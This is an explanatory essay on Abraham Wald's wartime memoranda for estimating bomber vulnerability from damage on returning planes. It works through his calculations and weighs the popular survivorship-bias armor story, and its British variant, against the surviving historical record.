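# Abraham Wald's bomber armor problem and survivorship bias

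## The bomber story and the documents behind it

The bomber armor problem is a standard example in statistics that comes from the Second World War. An air force wants to know which parts of a bomber most need protection, but it can examine only the planes that came home. Around 1943 Abraham Wald, a mathematician at Columbia University, wrote eight memoranda on how to estimate a plane's vulnerability from such evidence. Vulnerability here means the probability that a hit on the plane, or on a particular part of it, brings the plane down. The memoranda are mostly algebra, and most people know them through a short story that has become the usual illustration of survivorship bias.

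In the story, German defenses are shooting down too many American bombers in 1943. Armor would help, but it is heavy, and a plane can carry only a limited amount. Officers have charted the holes in the returning planes and found most of them in the fuselage and few around the engines, so they propose to armor the fuselage. Wald tells them to armor the engines instead. He reasons that enemy fire lands more or less anywhere on a plane, so few returning planes have holes in the engines because the planes hit there did not return. The officers take his advice. The mathematician Bill Casselman gives close to this version in *The Legend of Abraham Wald* before examining it. The parts of the plane vary between versions, and in Now I Know's *Seeing is Disbelieving* the undamaged places are the cockpit and the tail.

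An invented example shows why the advice could be right. Suppose that 200 bombers each take exactly one hit, 100 in the engines and 100 in the fuselage. The engine hits bring down 60 planes, and the fuselage hits bring down 10. Mechanics then count 40 returning planes with engine damage and 90 with fuselage damage. Anyone who treats those 130 planes as representative of the whole force will conclude that the fuselage takes more than two thirds of the hits and will put the armor there. Perfect armor could save 60 planes if it were placed around the engines, but only 10 if it were placed on the fuselage.

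But this conclusion assumes that the enemy hit the engines and the fuselage equally often, which the mechanics cannot see. If the enemy instead hit the engines of 44 planes and the fuselages of 156, the same 40 planes with engine hits and 90 with fuselage hits could still come home, and the total loss would still be 70.

| Enemy fire | Part hit | Planes hit | Lost | Returned | Share of hits that are fatal |
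|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | Engines | 100 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Even | Fuselage | 100 | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| Mostly on the fuselage | Engines | 44 | 4 | 40 | 9% |
| Mostly on the fuselage | Fuselage | 156 | 66 | 90 | 42% |

With the uneven fire, the officers who wanted to armor the fuselage would have been right, and the planes at the airfield would look the same. The two situations differ in their hit distribution, which is the share of all hits that land on each part of the plane, including hits on planes that never came back. Analysts need to get that distribution from another source before they can interpret a shortage of holes.

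Survivorship bias is the error of treating cases that passed a filter as if they represented all the cases that entered it. For the bombers, the filter was the flight home. The economics blog Conversable Economist gives other examples. The average return of today's mutual funds leaves out the funds that did badly and closed. Figures on the salaries of college graduates omit people who borrowed money for college and never finished, and a study of patients in a trauma unit misses those who died on the way there. The air force knew how many planes it had sent out, and therefore how many were missing. Many people who make this mistake lack that information. A list of open funds, for example, doesn't show how many have closed.

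Survivorship bias is a type of observation-selection effect, a distortion in evidence that arises because some outcomes were impossible to observe, either by a given method or by anyone. In survivorship bias, the unobservable outcomes are the ones that a selection process removed, and the person drawing the conclusion forgets about them. Inspectors at a home airfield could not find the engine hit that had brought a bomber down over Germany, though a German soldier at the wreck might have found it. Other outcomes, such as human extinction, would leave no one to observe them.

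### Wald and the Statistical Research Group

Wald (1902–1950) came from a Jewish family in Kolozsvár, Hungary (now Cluj, Romania). He earned a doctorate in geometry in Vienna in 1931. According to *Abraham Wald*, a biography in the MacTutor online archive of the history of mathematics, a Jew had little hope of an academic post in Vienna, and Wald supported himself by tutoring a banker, Karl Schlesinger, who drew him into economics. (Casselman says instead that Wald lost an academic post in Austria.) After the Nazi invasion of Austria in 1938, an invitation from the Cowles Commission, which sponsored economic research, enabled him to move to the United States. Of the nine members of his family who stayed behind, eight died at Auschwitz. By September 1938 he was studying statistics at Columbia under Harold Hotelling, and he joined the faculty in 1941. In 1950 he went to India to lecture at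 the government's invitation, and he and his wife died there in a plane crash. He never wrote a memoir, so there is no later account from him of his work on aircraft or whom he did it for.

Wald wrote the memoranda for the Statistical Research Group (SRG), a wartime group of statisticians at Columbia. The group grew out of American research on aiming and firing guns, which Warren Weaver headed. Weaver admired a mathematical theory of air combat by L. B. C. Cunningham, a British ballistics instructor, and showed Cunningham's papers to officers until they asked him for something less mathematical. According to *The mathematical management of uncertainty in Britain and America*, a history of this work, Weaver turned to Hotelling for help in the summer of 1942. Hotelling recommended two former students, W. Allen Wallis and Jacob Wolfowitz, who became the core of the SRG. The group worked for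 the Applied Mathematics Panel, part of the government's civilian organization for war research. Wallis was the group's director of research, and its members included Milton Friedman and George Stigler, who both later won Nobel Prizes in economics.

The first new question the SRG studied with Cunningham's theory was whether a fighter attacking a bomber from behind should carry eight .50-caliber guns or four 20 mm guns. The .50-caliber guns came out ahead under four of the five assumptions about vulnerability that the statisticians tried, and the 20 mm guns had a 20 percent advantage under the fifth. Weaver called the study "necessarily inconclusive", though he valued it for showing which information was lacking. Better figures for vulnerability, the subject of Wald's memoranda, would evidently have helped.

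As Casselman understands Wallis's 1980 memoir, the SRG answered the military's questions but hardly ever advised on what to do with the answers. A statistician who told officers where to put the armor would have departed from that practice, but there were exceptions. Liu (2025), in *That Survivorship Bias Plane*, quotes Wallis on several high-ranking officers who flew to Washington in December 1944, during the Battle of the Bulge. They spent a day discussing how to set the fuzes of shells meant to burst in the air above ground troops, then flew back and applied advice from Friedman, among others. The SRG's usual practice therefore makes the scene with Wald and the officers only somewhat less likely.

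### The eight memoranda

*A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (Wald, 1980) is a posthumous reprint of eight memoranda, each covering one part of the problem. Its footnotes give the original numbers, SRG 85, 87, 88, 89, 96, 103, 109 and 126, along with a parallel series from the Applied Mathematics Panel, 76.1 to 76.8. If the SRG numbered its memoranda in order, it issued 34 others between Wald's first and his last, which suggests that he returned to the subject amid much other work.

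Parts I to IV treat the plane as a whole. The air force knows how many planes went out and how many returned with no hits, one hit, two hits and so on. Wald wants the probability that a plane survives a given number of hits. In Part I he derives an equation relating these quantities and solves it by assuming that a plane's chance of surviving a hit does not depend on the hits it has already taken. In Part II he assumes only that a damaged plane is no more likely to survive the next hit than an undamaged one, and looks for the lowest chances of survival that the data allow. The exact calculation requires solving a large number of equations, so in Part III he works out approximations. In Part IV he shows that knowing limits on how fast hits weaken a plane gives both a lower and an upper bound on its chance of survival.

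Part V is the closest to the popular story. Wald divides the plane into areas that differ in vulnerability. His worked example uses hypothetical data and four areas: the engines, the fuselage, the fuel system and everything else. He points out that damage to returning planes is not enough to work out both where the hits fell and how deadly they were. He therefore assumes the distribution of hits is known, either from how the enemy's guns scatter their fire or from a trial in which someone fires dummy bullets and records where they strike.

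Before Part VI, Wald treats the number of planes as so large that he can ignore chance. In Part VI he drops that simplification and calculates how far an estimate from a few hundred planes might be off. He does this for the plane as a whole, under the independence assumption.

Part VII is a set of remarks, several of them practical. For instance, Wald notes that the angle of attack varies from one combat to another, which changes the chance of hitting any particular part of the plane. He also finds that even when the distribution of hits is entirely unknown, one can often get a useful lower bound on the chance that a plane survives a hit to a given part.

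In Part VIII, Wald brings in the enemy's weapons. His example has flak, a 20 mm cannon and a 7.9 mm machine gun, and the difficulty is that the air force may not know in what proportions the enemy uses them. Casselman counts only one memorandum on the different sections of the plane, which must be Part V, but Parts VII and VIII take the subject further. Near the end of Part VIII, Wald remarks that results of this kind could serve as guides for placing armor.

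### How the papers survived

Wald never published the memoranda. When the SRG closed its office after the war, Wallis took some loose papers and kept a large box of them in his house in Rochester, New York, until he moved out around 1980. He brought the box to Phil DePoy of the Center for Naval Analyses (CNA), a research organization that worked for the US Navy. Wallis probably chose CNA because it was then an affiliate of the University of Rochester, where he had worked for many years. DePoy told Casselman that he read everything, decided that most of it was not worth preserving, and saved only a package of items by Wald. After light editing, CNA published them as a 100-page report, Wald (1980), which its catalog dates to July 7 of that year.

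DePoy was recalling this decades later, and not every detail can be right. He remembered Wallis walking into his office after moving to Washington to become an under secretary at the State Department. But Wallis held that post under President Reagan, who took office in January 1981, half a year after the reprint came out. Wallis had also written in June 1980, in a note that Conversable Economist reproduces, that arrangements for publishing Wald's work were in place. The box must have changed hands earlier than DePoy thought, but his mistake about the date is no reason to doubt that the box existed.

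The reprint was probably not the only thing that kept Wald's memoranda from being forgotten. In his covering note to it, DePoy wrote that some copies of the originals had been available before, and that analysts had used the method on data from the Korean and Vietnam wars. He thought the work worth publishing partly for its historical interest and partly because it was still relevant. Liu writes that the memoranda remained classified until 1980. DePoy does not mention secrecy in his note, but both accounts may be true, since a classified paper can circulate among people with clearance to read it.

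DePoy kept Wald's papers from the box but did not keep the rest, which may have mattered more for the history than for the mathematics. If the box also held a letter in which the air force explained what it wanted to know, or a note of a meeting about armor, that is lost. Wallis reported in 1980 that the National Archives held the SRG's final report and other documents from the group. But anyone checking the bomber story has to work from records that were themselves selected, so a missing document is weak evidence that the event never took place.

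What did Wald calculate, and what did he need to know about the lost planes to do it? How much of the story, including the officers and the advice about the engines, do the surviving documents support?

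## How Wald estimated vulnerability from the planes that came back

Wald first estimates the vulnerability of the plane as a whole, using the number of planes sent out and the numbers that returned with no hits, one hit, two hits, and so on. The calculation needs only the total number of lost planes, so it doesn't require finding their wrecks.

Wald's first simplification, as Casselman notes, is to assume that enemy fire brought down every missing plane, although mechanical failures also caused losses during the war. If the assumption holds, every plane that was not hit returned to the airfield, where the mechanics can count it.

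### The basic equation

Let a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on be the shares of all planes sent that return with exactly zero, one, two and so on hits, and let Q₁, Q₂ and so on be the chances that a plane survives one hit, two hits and so on. The mechanics can observe every a but none of the Qs.

To connect them, Wald imagines that the enemy fires dummy bullets, which leave a mark but do no damage. Every plane then comes home, and the mechanics can count how many took exactly j hits. Call their share bⱼ. With real bullets only a fraction Qⱼ of those planes would return, so aⱼ = bⱼ × Qⱼ, and dividing aⱼ by Qⱼ recovers the original share. If half of all planes survive three hits, for example, then four planes that return with three hits stand for eight that would have taken three. Adding up these shares for every number of hits from one upward gives the share of planes that took any hits at all, which is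 everything except the undamaged share:

a₁/Q₁ + a₂/Q₂ + … + aₙ/Qₙ = 1 − a₀

Here n is the highest number of hits on any returning plane. Wald assumes that no plane, including those lost, was hit more than n times. This is reasonable if the force is large, because if some planes had taken more hits, a few of them should have returned.

There is only one equation for n unknown chances, so it can't be solved without a further assumption. The simplest is the independence assumption: earlier hits make no difference, so every hit has the same survival chance q, and the chance of surviving j hits is q multiplied by itself j times. In the example in Part I, 400 planes go out and 20 are lost. Of the 380 that return, 320 have no hits, and the other 60 have between one and five. The equation becomes

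0.08/q + 0.05/q² + 0.01/q³ + 0.005/q⁴ + 0.005/q⁵ = 0.20

and its only solution between 0 and 1 is q = 0.851. Each hit therefore has about a 15 percent chance of bringing the plane down. Putting q back into the equation shows how it accounts for the 20 missing planes:

| Hits | Planes returned | Chance of surviving that many hits | Planes with that many hits if the bullets were dummies | Of these, lost |
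|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 0.851 | 37.6 | 5.6 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.724 | 27.6 | 7.6 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.616 | 6.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.524 | 3.8 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.446 | 4.5 | 2.5 |

A plane in the row for three hits may have gone down on the first hit, because the row shows how many hits it would have taken if it had kept flying.

Casselman finds the dummy bullets a bit obscure and derives the same equation by counting backward from the planes with the most hits. Two planes returned with five hits. If 85.1 percent of planes survive a fifth hit, about 2.35 planes must have received one. Those planes and the two that returned with four hits had all survived a fourth hit, so about 5.1 planes must have received a fourth. Continuing back to the first hit gives 80 planes, which matches the number that either returned damaged or were lost. The count also places about 12 of the 20 losses at the first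 hit and five at the second. Because it follows only the hits that planes actually received, it still works if damaged planes fall behind and draw extra fire.

In 1984, Marc Mangel and Francisco Samaniego published *Abraham Wald's Work on Aircraft Survivability*, a guide to the memoranda. They keep Wald's derivation and advise readers to try the problem themselves before reading it. Casselman calls the guide very valuable and expects most people who try the problem to come up with a more complicated solution than Wald's.

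The estimate depends on why the planes were lost. Suppose that five of the 20 lost planes crashed through mechanical failure without being hit. Then the enemy hit 75 planes rather than 80, and the equation gives a chance of surviving a hit of about 0.88, so a hit is fatal 12 percent of the time instead of 15. A higher loss rate does not necessarily mean that each hit is more dangerous. In Wald's second example, a force loses 20 percent of its planes, four times the rate in the first, but the chance of surviving a hit is 0.87. The second force loses more planes because they are hit more often.

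### When hits add up

The independence assumption is doubtful for some kinds of damage. A plane with two engines may get home on one but not without either, so a hit to the second engine is more dangerous than a hit to the first. Casselman thinks the assumption is not far from the truth, but offers no data for this. The assumption can't be tested from the counts of returning planes, because many patterns of survival fit them equally well.

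In Parts II and III, Wald therefore assumes only that each hit is at least as dangerous as the one before, and looks for the lowest survival chances that fit the data from the same 400 planes.

| Hits | Chance of survival under independence | Lowest chance if later hits may be more dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.09 |

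The last row gives the worst case for five hits, in which the first four hits never bring a plane down and the fifth causes all 20 losses. In that case, 22 planes took five hits and two of them returned, which is 9 percent. For a single hit, the worst case is independence, where earlier hits don't make later ones more dangerous. If later hits were more dangerous, they would account for more of the losses and the first hit for fewer. The worst cases in the table therefore can't all be true together, and each is a limit only for its own row.

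The doubtful assumption therefore hardly matters for a plane with one or two hits, but it changes the result by a factor of five for a plane with five hits. In *Gone with the Planes*, Fe (2022) interprets this as an early case of what econometricians now call partial identification, an approach he associates with Charles Manski. The analyst reports the range of answers that the data permit and shows which assumptions narrow it.

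In Part IV, Wald narrows the limits in this way by assuming that each hit cuts a plane's chance of surviving the next one to between 80 and 90 percent of what it was. In a new hypothetical data set where 9 percent of the planes are lost, the chance of surviving three hits must then lie between about 0.43 and 0.48, and the chance of surviving five between 0.09 and 0.15. Those limits are tight, but the 80 and 90 percent figures have to come from a source other than the returning planes.

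In Part VI, Wald calculates how far off the estimate could be by chance. His example has 500 planes, of which 25 are lost and 75 return with hits, and he again assumes that earlier hits don't change a plane's chance of surviving the next one. The best estimate of q, the chance of surviving a hit, is 0.850. He works out how much the left side of the basic equation would vary by chance, and keeps every value of q for which the two sides differ by no more than that. The 95 percent interval runs from 0.801 to 0.912, so a raid by 500 bombers is too small to tell whether a hit brings down about one plane in five or one in eleven.

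### Engines and fuselage

In Part V, Wald divides the plane into parts. His hypothetical force again has 400 planes, and this time 359 return: 240 without a hit, 68 with one, 29 with two, 12 with three and 10 with four. The returning planes have 202 hits in total. Assuming independence, the basic equation gives an overall survival chance of 0.85 per hit.

To estimate the vulnerability of each part, Wald also needs to know how hits are distributed across the plane. He assumes that each part's share of the hits is proportional to the area it exposes to the enemy.

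| Part | Exposed area (sq. ft.) | Share of all hits | Hits found on returning planes | Share of hits found | Chance that a hit is fatal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engines | 35 | 26.9% | 39 | 19.3% | 0.39 |
| Fuselage | 45 | 34.6% | 78 | 38.6% | 0.05 |
| Fuel system | 20 | 15.4% | 31 | 15.4% | 0.15 |
| Everything else | 30 | 23.1% | 54 | 26.7% | 0.02 |

The last column is based on the chance of surviving a hit to each part, which equals the part's share of the hits found, divided by its share of all hits and multiplied by the overall survival chance. For the engines, that is 0.193 ÷ 0.269 × 0.85, or 0.61, so the chance that a hit is fatal is 0.39.

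If planes take 1,000 hits, they survive 850 of them. On the planes that return, 19.3 percent of those 850 hits, or 164, are on the engines. Since 269 of the 1,000 hits land on the engines, planes survive 164 of 269 engine hits.

In this example the fuselage has twice as many holes as the engines, and a hit there is about an eighth as dangerous. This matches the popular story, but the rule people usually draw from it, to armor the part with the fewest holes, would have failed. The fuel system has the fewest holes, 31, because it is small, and a hit there is no more dangerous than an average hit. The sign that the engines are vulnerable is that they have only 1.1 holes per square foot, while every other part has at least 1.5.

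Mangel and Samaniego use a variant of this example, which Mabry (2010) reproduces in *Aircraft Survivability*. They keep the four areas but combine them with the 400 planes of Part I, and give the engines 18.6 percent of the hits found, the fuselage 38.2 percent and the fuel system 17.7 percent. With these figures, Wald's formula makes an engine hit fatal 41 percent of the time, close to his own result, but a fuel system hit fatal only 2 percent of the time, down from 15 percent. The returning planes in Part I had only 102 hits in total, so 17.7 percent is 18 hits. If the mechanics had found 16, the estimate would have been about 13 percent. Part VI deals with chance errors only for the plane as a whole, and the estimates for its parts are evidently much more sensitive to them.

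### Rarely hit, or deadly when hit

That calculation depends on the assumed hit distribution, and Wald gives a short proof that this distribution cannot be inferred from the returning planes. Suppose that a plane has two parts, and that every hit on every returning plane is on the first. This could be because the enemy never hits the second part or because every plane hit there goes down. The returning planes would look the same in either case, so inspecting them could not show which explanation is right.

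The missing information has to come from the scatter of the enemy's guns or from a firing trial with real dummy bullets, unlike those in Part I, which were only a device for deriving an equation. The exposed areas in the example are a cruder substitute. Wald defines these areas as seen from the direction of attack, so an analyst would need at least a rough idea of where the enemy was shooting from.

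Area would also mislead if the enemy aimed at particular parts. German gunners had some reason to: Liu reproduces a poster from 1943 that marks the wing between the inner engines as the most sensitive part of the B-24 bomber. To see how much this could matter, keep the 202 hits and the overall survival chance of 0.85 from Part V, and change only the share of fire that the engines draw:

| Engines' share of all hits | Chance that an engine hit is fatal |
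|---|---|
| 16.4% | 0 |
| 20% | 0.18 |
| 26.9% (Wald's figure) | 0.39 |
| 31.4% | 0.48 |

The first and last rows show the limits on the engines' share of the fire. If the engines drew less than 16.4 percent, planes would have survived more engine hits than they received, which is impossible. If the engines drew more than 31.4 percent, the same would be true of hits to some other part. Within those limits, an engine hit could be completely harmless or could account for every loss, and the returning planes would look the same. The story depends on the estimate for the engines, which is the estimate most sensitive to the assumed shares. Lowering the engines' share from 27 percent to 20 percent, an error one could easily make when guessing the angle of attack, more than halves the estimated danger of an engine hit.

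In Part VII, Wald considers what can be estimated if the distribution of hits is entirely unknown. He assumes the worst about one part, that the enemy brought down every missing plane by hitting it there. In the example of Part V, if the 39 engine hits were on 39 different planes, then at most 41 others went down with engine hits, so a plane survives such a hit at least 39 times out of 80, and the hit is fatal at most 51 percent of the time. This limit can show that a part is less vulnerable than feared, without any knowledge of where the enemy aimed. But it can never show that a part is dangerous, which is the evidence an officer who wants to armor the engines would need.

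### From vulnerability to armor

The most extreme figure in the memoranda comes from a hypothetical raid in Part VIII, in which 634 planes attack, 32 are lost, and the rest return with 399 hits from flak, 20 mm cannon and 7.9 mm machine guns. Wald assumes that flak arrives from in front and below and that the other two weapons fire head-on, and from this he works out how each weapon's hits would spread over the plane. He does not know how often the enemy uses each weapon, so he also assumes that the toughest part of the plane is about equally safe from all three.

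The greatest vulnerability is 0.534, for a 20 mm shell that hits an engine. The next greatest is 0.194, for a machine-gun bullet that hits the forward fuselage, where the pilots sit. Of the 50 hits from 20 mm shells that the mechanics find, only seven are on the engines, compared with about 12 expected from the engines' area. Wald leaves sampling error out of this part, but an analyst working with real data would want to include it when an estimate depends on so few hits.

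Wald offers such results as a guide for armor and for predicting the losses of a future mission. They aren't enough to decide where the armor should go, though, because vulnerability doesn't account for how often each kind of hit occurs. By his figures, of every 1,000 hits in the raid, about 35 are 20 mm shells on the engines, and 19 of these are fatal. About 20 are machine-gun bullets in the forward fuselage, the second most dangerous kind of hit, and four of these are fatal. About 485 are flak hits outside the engines, fuel system and forward fuselage. These are among the least dangerous, with less than 3 percent fatal, but they are so common that they produce 14 fatal hits.

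In Part V the two measures happen to agree, because engine hits are the deadliest and also make up about 70 percent of the fatal hits. If perfect armor made engine hits harmless and changed nothing else, the force would lose about 14 planes instead of 41. Perfect armor on the fuselage would only reduce losses to about 36.

No armor is perfect, though, and as Casselman notes, its weight lowers a plane's performance. A slower bomber may take more hits, and one that carries fewer bombs may have to fly more missions to do the same damage. It is therefore useful to compare the fatal hits that armor prevents with the weight it adds. If armor weighs the same per square foot everywhere, the engines in Part V are still the best place for it, followed by the fuel system and then, far behind, the fuselage. But the flak hits in Part VIII are spread over more than half of the plane's exposed area, so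 preventing them would take a great deal of metal.

The value of armor also depends on what it can stop. A plate that keeps out a 7.9 mm bullet may do little against a 20 mm shell, and in that case armor helps least against the hit most likely to bring a plane down. An engineer could shoot at armored engines and weigh the plates, but the memoranda contain no results from such tests and no plate weights.

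## Where the popular story departs from the record

The popular story makes five claims that the mathematics cannot settle: that officers wanted to armor the parts with the most holes, that Wald corrected them in person, that the engines of returning planes were unmarked, that the air force took his advice, and that this saved crews. When Casselman looked for evidence in 2016, he found only the eight memoranda and two vague mentions in Wallis's 1980 memoir of the SRG. In one, Wallis writes that the group devised a way to determine vulnerability from the damage that American planes had survived. In the other, he lists a note of his own, *Uses for Aircraft Vulnerability Figures*, among the group's reports. Neither passage mentions Wald. Casselman concluded that the rest of the story was fiction or, at best, "plausible reconstruction".

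He later added a postscript calling his indignation overblown. The statistician Stephen Stigler, whose father George had belonged to the SRG, had told him about a second piece by Wallis. This rejoinder, little more than a page long, followed the memoir in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association*.

### What Wallis remembered

In the rejoinder, which Conversable Economist quotes, Wallis writes that the military "was inclined to provide protection for those parts" that had the most hits on returning planes. Wald assumed "on good evidence" that hits in combat were spread evenly over the plane. Returning planes would therefore have fewer hits on the more vulnerable parts, and Wald based his methods of estimation on this. Wallis's first-hand account is the best evidence for the first claim.

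Wallis was in a good position to know what the military wanted, since he directed the group's research and had written about the uses of its vulnerability figures. But he was writing 37 years after the event, and joked in the memoir that he could hardly recall having the "37 year old's memory" he still had in 1950. He could have taken his account of the statistics from Wald's papers, which he was then arranging to publish, but Wald doesn't mention in them what the military wanted. For that, Wallis must have relied on memory or on some other document, perhaps one from the box of SRG papers that he gave away.

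In a passage that Liu quotes, Wallis dismisses as legend the claim that officials classified Wald's work and took it away from him because he lacked security clearance. That makes it less likely that Wallis passed on the armor story carelessly, though he could still have misremembered it. Stephen Stigler recalled that his father and Wallis had both mentioned Wald's aircraft work several times. Casselman doesn't report whether either of them talked about officers or armor.

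The words "on good evidence" are harder to accept. In Part VIII, Wald distributes the hits in proportion to exposed area, but he cites no evidence that they fell that way. He calls the method simplified and says that better technical data would allow more accurate estimates.

### The officers, the engines and the meeting

The aviation writer Bill Sweetman, in *Everything you’ve been told about the ‘Chickenpox bomber’ is wrong* (2024), doubts that anyone needed a mathematician to point out that the engines needed protection. He argues that fighter pilots knew the engines and the cockpit were the vital parts of a bomber, and that it is hard to believe bomber designers did not.

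The Air Ministry's official history, *The Origins and Development of Operational Research in the Royal Air Force* (1963), reports that people generally blamed losses in the first two years of the war on a holed fuel tank, a stopped engine, a dead pilot or damaged controls. Nobody had yet analyzed the causes precisely, but this list already includes the parts that the officers in the popular story overlook.

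Bombers carried armor before Wald wrote about the problem. Liu reproduces a German handbook from September 1942. Its compilers assumed that every enemy plane had at least makeshift armor behind the pilot, and they marked protected fuel tanks on the B-17. A 1943 German poster of the B-24 shows armor around the cockpit and the gun turrets, where the crew were.

The officers in the popular story seem never to have considered that a bomber needs its engines, which is not believable. Wallis's milder statement is believable, because officers could know that engines were vital and still want more armor on a fuselage full of holes. They might even have had a good reason, since Wald's measure of vulnerability counts only lost planes. If a bullet through the fuselage kills a gunner and the bomber flies home, his method treats that hit as harmless.

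Sweetman's remark about fighter pilots also bears on the assumption that hits are spread evenly. On the German posters of the B-17 and the B-24, the most sensitive part is the wing between the inner engines, which Liu takes to mean the fuel tanks. A unit attached to the US Eighth Air Force made the surviving copy of the B-24 poster in October 1943, so the Americans had this information too. The posters are evidence of what German airmen were taught, but their bullets may have landed elsewhere. Flak gunners on the ground could not aim at a particular engine, and flak accounts for 294 of the 399 hits on returning planes in Wald's hypothetical raid.

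Aimed fire does not necessarily undermine the advice to armor the engines. If German pilots aimed at the engines, as Sweetman believes, the engines took more than their share of hits, and a shortage of engine holes on returning planes would mean that engine hits were even deadlier than Wald's method suggests. A lack of holes could mislead for parts that the enemy avoided, since few holes in a wingtip, for example, might only mean that nobody was shooting at it.

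Some versions of the story go further and say that the returning planes had no engine holes at all. Michael Michelsen, in *Making Aircraft Survivable*, an undated article that includes a drawing from 2021, writes that bullet holes were never found in the engines. In Wald's own hypothetical examples, the returning planes have 39 engine hits in Part V and 45 in Part VIII. By his formula, if no plane returned with a hole in a particular part, every hit to that part would have to be fatal. That is unlikely for the engines of a four-engined bomber, which could often fly home on three.

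There is no evidence for the meeting between Wald and the officers. The National Defense Research Committee's (1946) report on the Applied Mathematics Panel, the SRG's parent body, describes a more bureaucratic process. The panel undertook about 200 studies, roughly half of them at the direct request of the armed services. Its subjects included the vulnerability of aircraft and the best defense against enemy fire. A committee of mathematicians met weekly to examine the requests. For its studies of bombing, at least, the panel got much of its data from the services' own operations analysts. The military may well have asked the question that Wald answered, but his answer could have reached it as a series of memoranda, without any officer visiting Columbia.

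### Did the advice change any planes?

Casselman's claim that Wald says nothing about what the military should do is slightly too strong. Wald presents the results in Part VIII as "guides for locating protective armor", so he clearly had armor in mind as a use for the method, but a conclusion about an invented raid is not a recommendation to modify the B-17. Wallis's note on the uses of vulnerability figures would be a better place to look for such a recommendation, if a copy survives.

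The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg, in *How Not to Be Wrong* (2014), writes that the military quickly put Wald's recommendations into effect and that the navy and the air force were still using them in Korea and Vietnam. Sweetman asks where they were put into effect. Nobody has yet identified a production block of the B-17G or the B-24J, the late versions of the two main American heavy bombers, in which the armor changed because of Wald. Sweetman adds that by the time Wald finished, the final versions were already flying with essentially the protection they kept for the rest of the war. His question about production remains unanswered, but his chronology is loose. He has those versions flying after heavy losses over Berlin, which American bombers first attacked in March 1944.

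A British modification from the same period is much better documented. In September 1942, analysts at RAF Bomber Command found that about a quarter of the German planes shot down over Britain fell in flames, and they suggested that British bombers were burning at a similar rate over Germany. The German planes, which crashed where the British could see them, thus provided evidence about the British planes that did not return. The Royal Aircraft Establishment then fired one incendiary round into each of two partly filled fuel tanks, and both exploded. In April 1943 Bomber Command demanded that all its four-engined bombers carry a system to fill the empty space in their tanks with nitrogen. The work had the highest priority, yet the first plane with the system did not operate until April 1944, and it had to be withdrawn because of defects. If the Americans had quickly rearranged the armor on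 their bombers, one would expect to find similar evidence of a request, an order, a date and some modified planes.

Ellenberg's claim about later wars has some basis. Analysts did use Wald's method on data from Korea and Vietnam, according to DePoy's covering note for the Center for Naval Analyses. But Ellenberg's claim is about Wald's recommendations, not his method of calculation. Sweetman argues that air forces had abandoned most of the lessons about survivability by the time of Korea, because jets were so sensitive to weight that designers left out armor and self-sealing tanks. Experience in Vietnam revived interest in the subject and influenced the heavily protected A-10 attack plane. DePoy's and Sweetman's accounts are compatible, since analysts can estimate the vulnerability of a plane without armor.

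Jesse Beckett, in *Statistician Abraham Wald’s Counterintuitive Insight Saved Lives*, admits that there are no statistics on the crews Wald is supposed to have saved, then supposes that many people are alive because of him. Michelsen does the same. Even if someone found that the armor had changed, a later fall in losses would not be enough to show that the change had worked. Bomber Command's loss rate declined steadily after early 1944, apart from two costly raids in March, and the Air Ministry connects this decline with new tactics for confusing German night fighters. To isolate the effect of armor, one would want to compare planes with and without it on the same raids.

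### The British version

In another version, RAF Bomber Command surveys its returning planes and proposes to armor the most damaged areas. The physicist Patrick Blackett, who runs its operational research section, tells the command to armor the undamaged areas instead. Some accounts combine the two versions. In Mother Jones' *Counterintuitive World* (2010), the RAF loses the planes and Wald explains the mistake. John Cook's *Selection bias and bombers* (2008) also connects Wald with the British, which surprised a reader who had always heard that Wald worked for the US Navy.

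The Air Ministry's history shows that this version names the wrong man. B. G. Dickins headed Bomber Command's operational research section from its formation in September 1941. Blackett headed Coastal Command's section from June 1941 and took charge of naval operational research at the Admiralty in January 1942.

Part of Dickins's section, under E. A. Lovell, did survey damage to returning bombers to work out why others were lost. Lovell's team found the existing paperwork inadequate and introduced a form with diagrams for marking damage. The team also issued a handbook, because air and ground crews often misjudged what had caused a hole. From February 1943, trained engineers inspected damaged planes in each bomber group. The US Army Air Forces copied this system for its own bombers, so American officers could have had charts much like those in the story.

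The British analysts also collected some of the information that Wald needed beyond the damage counts. Working with army researchers, they found that flak hit planes from below twice as often as from above, which helped them calculate how many hits to expect on each part of a plane.

At other times the section seems to have trusted the evidence from returning bombers too much. It judged the Halifax's partly electric gun turrets less vulnerable than the Lancaster's hydraulic ones, and it found damage to the electrical parts in only one of every 450 sorties among returning planes. That low rate could mean that the electrical parts were tough or rarely hit, or that German fighters shot down the bombers whose turrets had failed.

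Armor for the crew raises a similar question. In February 1943 the section examined casualties aboard returning bombers. Counting each crew member's flight separately, it found about one casualty from flak per 1,000 flights and slightly fewer from fighters. Its analysis also indicated that very few bombers were lost mainly because the pilot had been killed or badly wounded. The number of wounded pilots who got home cannot establish that, just as engine holes in returning planes cannot show how many planes went down with engine hits. The Air Ministry does not explain how the section reached its conclusion about the lost bombers. A year later the section advised against American-style flak jackets, estimating that they would prevent only one slight or moderate casualty per 1,000 individual flights. Britain did not manufacture body armor for its aircrew.

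The jackets' weight and the fatigue they would cause were reasons to reject them regardless of the casualty figures. But if the estimate came mainly from men who returned, this documented British decision is nearly the reverse of the Blackett story, because the analysts relied on survivors and recommended less armor. The history's account of aircraft vulnerability doesn't mention Blackett or anyone else redirecting armor to undamaged parts, although it is only a few pages long and could have left out such an episode.

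### How the story grew

Casselman thinks the modern story may have grown from a letter about fossils. As Cobb (2009) explains, two paleontologists had found twice as many injuries on the right side of trilobites, extinct marine animals, as on the left. They suggested that predators preferred to attack from the right. In May 1989 Stephen Stigler replied in *Nature* that predators might have attacked both sides equally often, and that animals bitten on the right might have been more likely to survive and leave a scarred fossil.

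Stigler used the planes to illustrate a point about trilobites. In his letter, quoted in Sketchplanations' *Survivorship bias*, he writes that the military was considering heavy armor for the most-hit parts of fighters until "statisticians pointed out the fallacy of that argument". He adds that the pilot's head, the most vulnerable part of all, had no serious scar in the planes that returned. Wallis had written only that Wald devised methods, not that statisticians corrected the military. Stigler may have heard this from his father or Wallis, or he may have sharpened the story to make his point.

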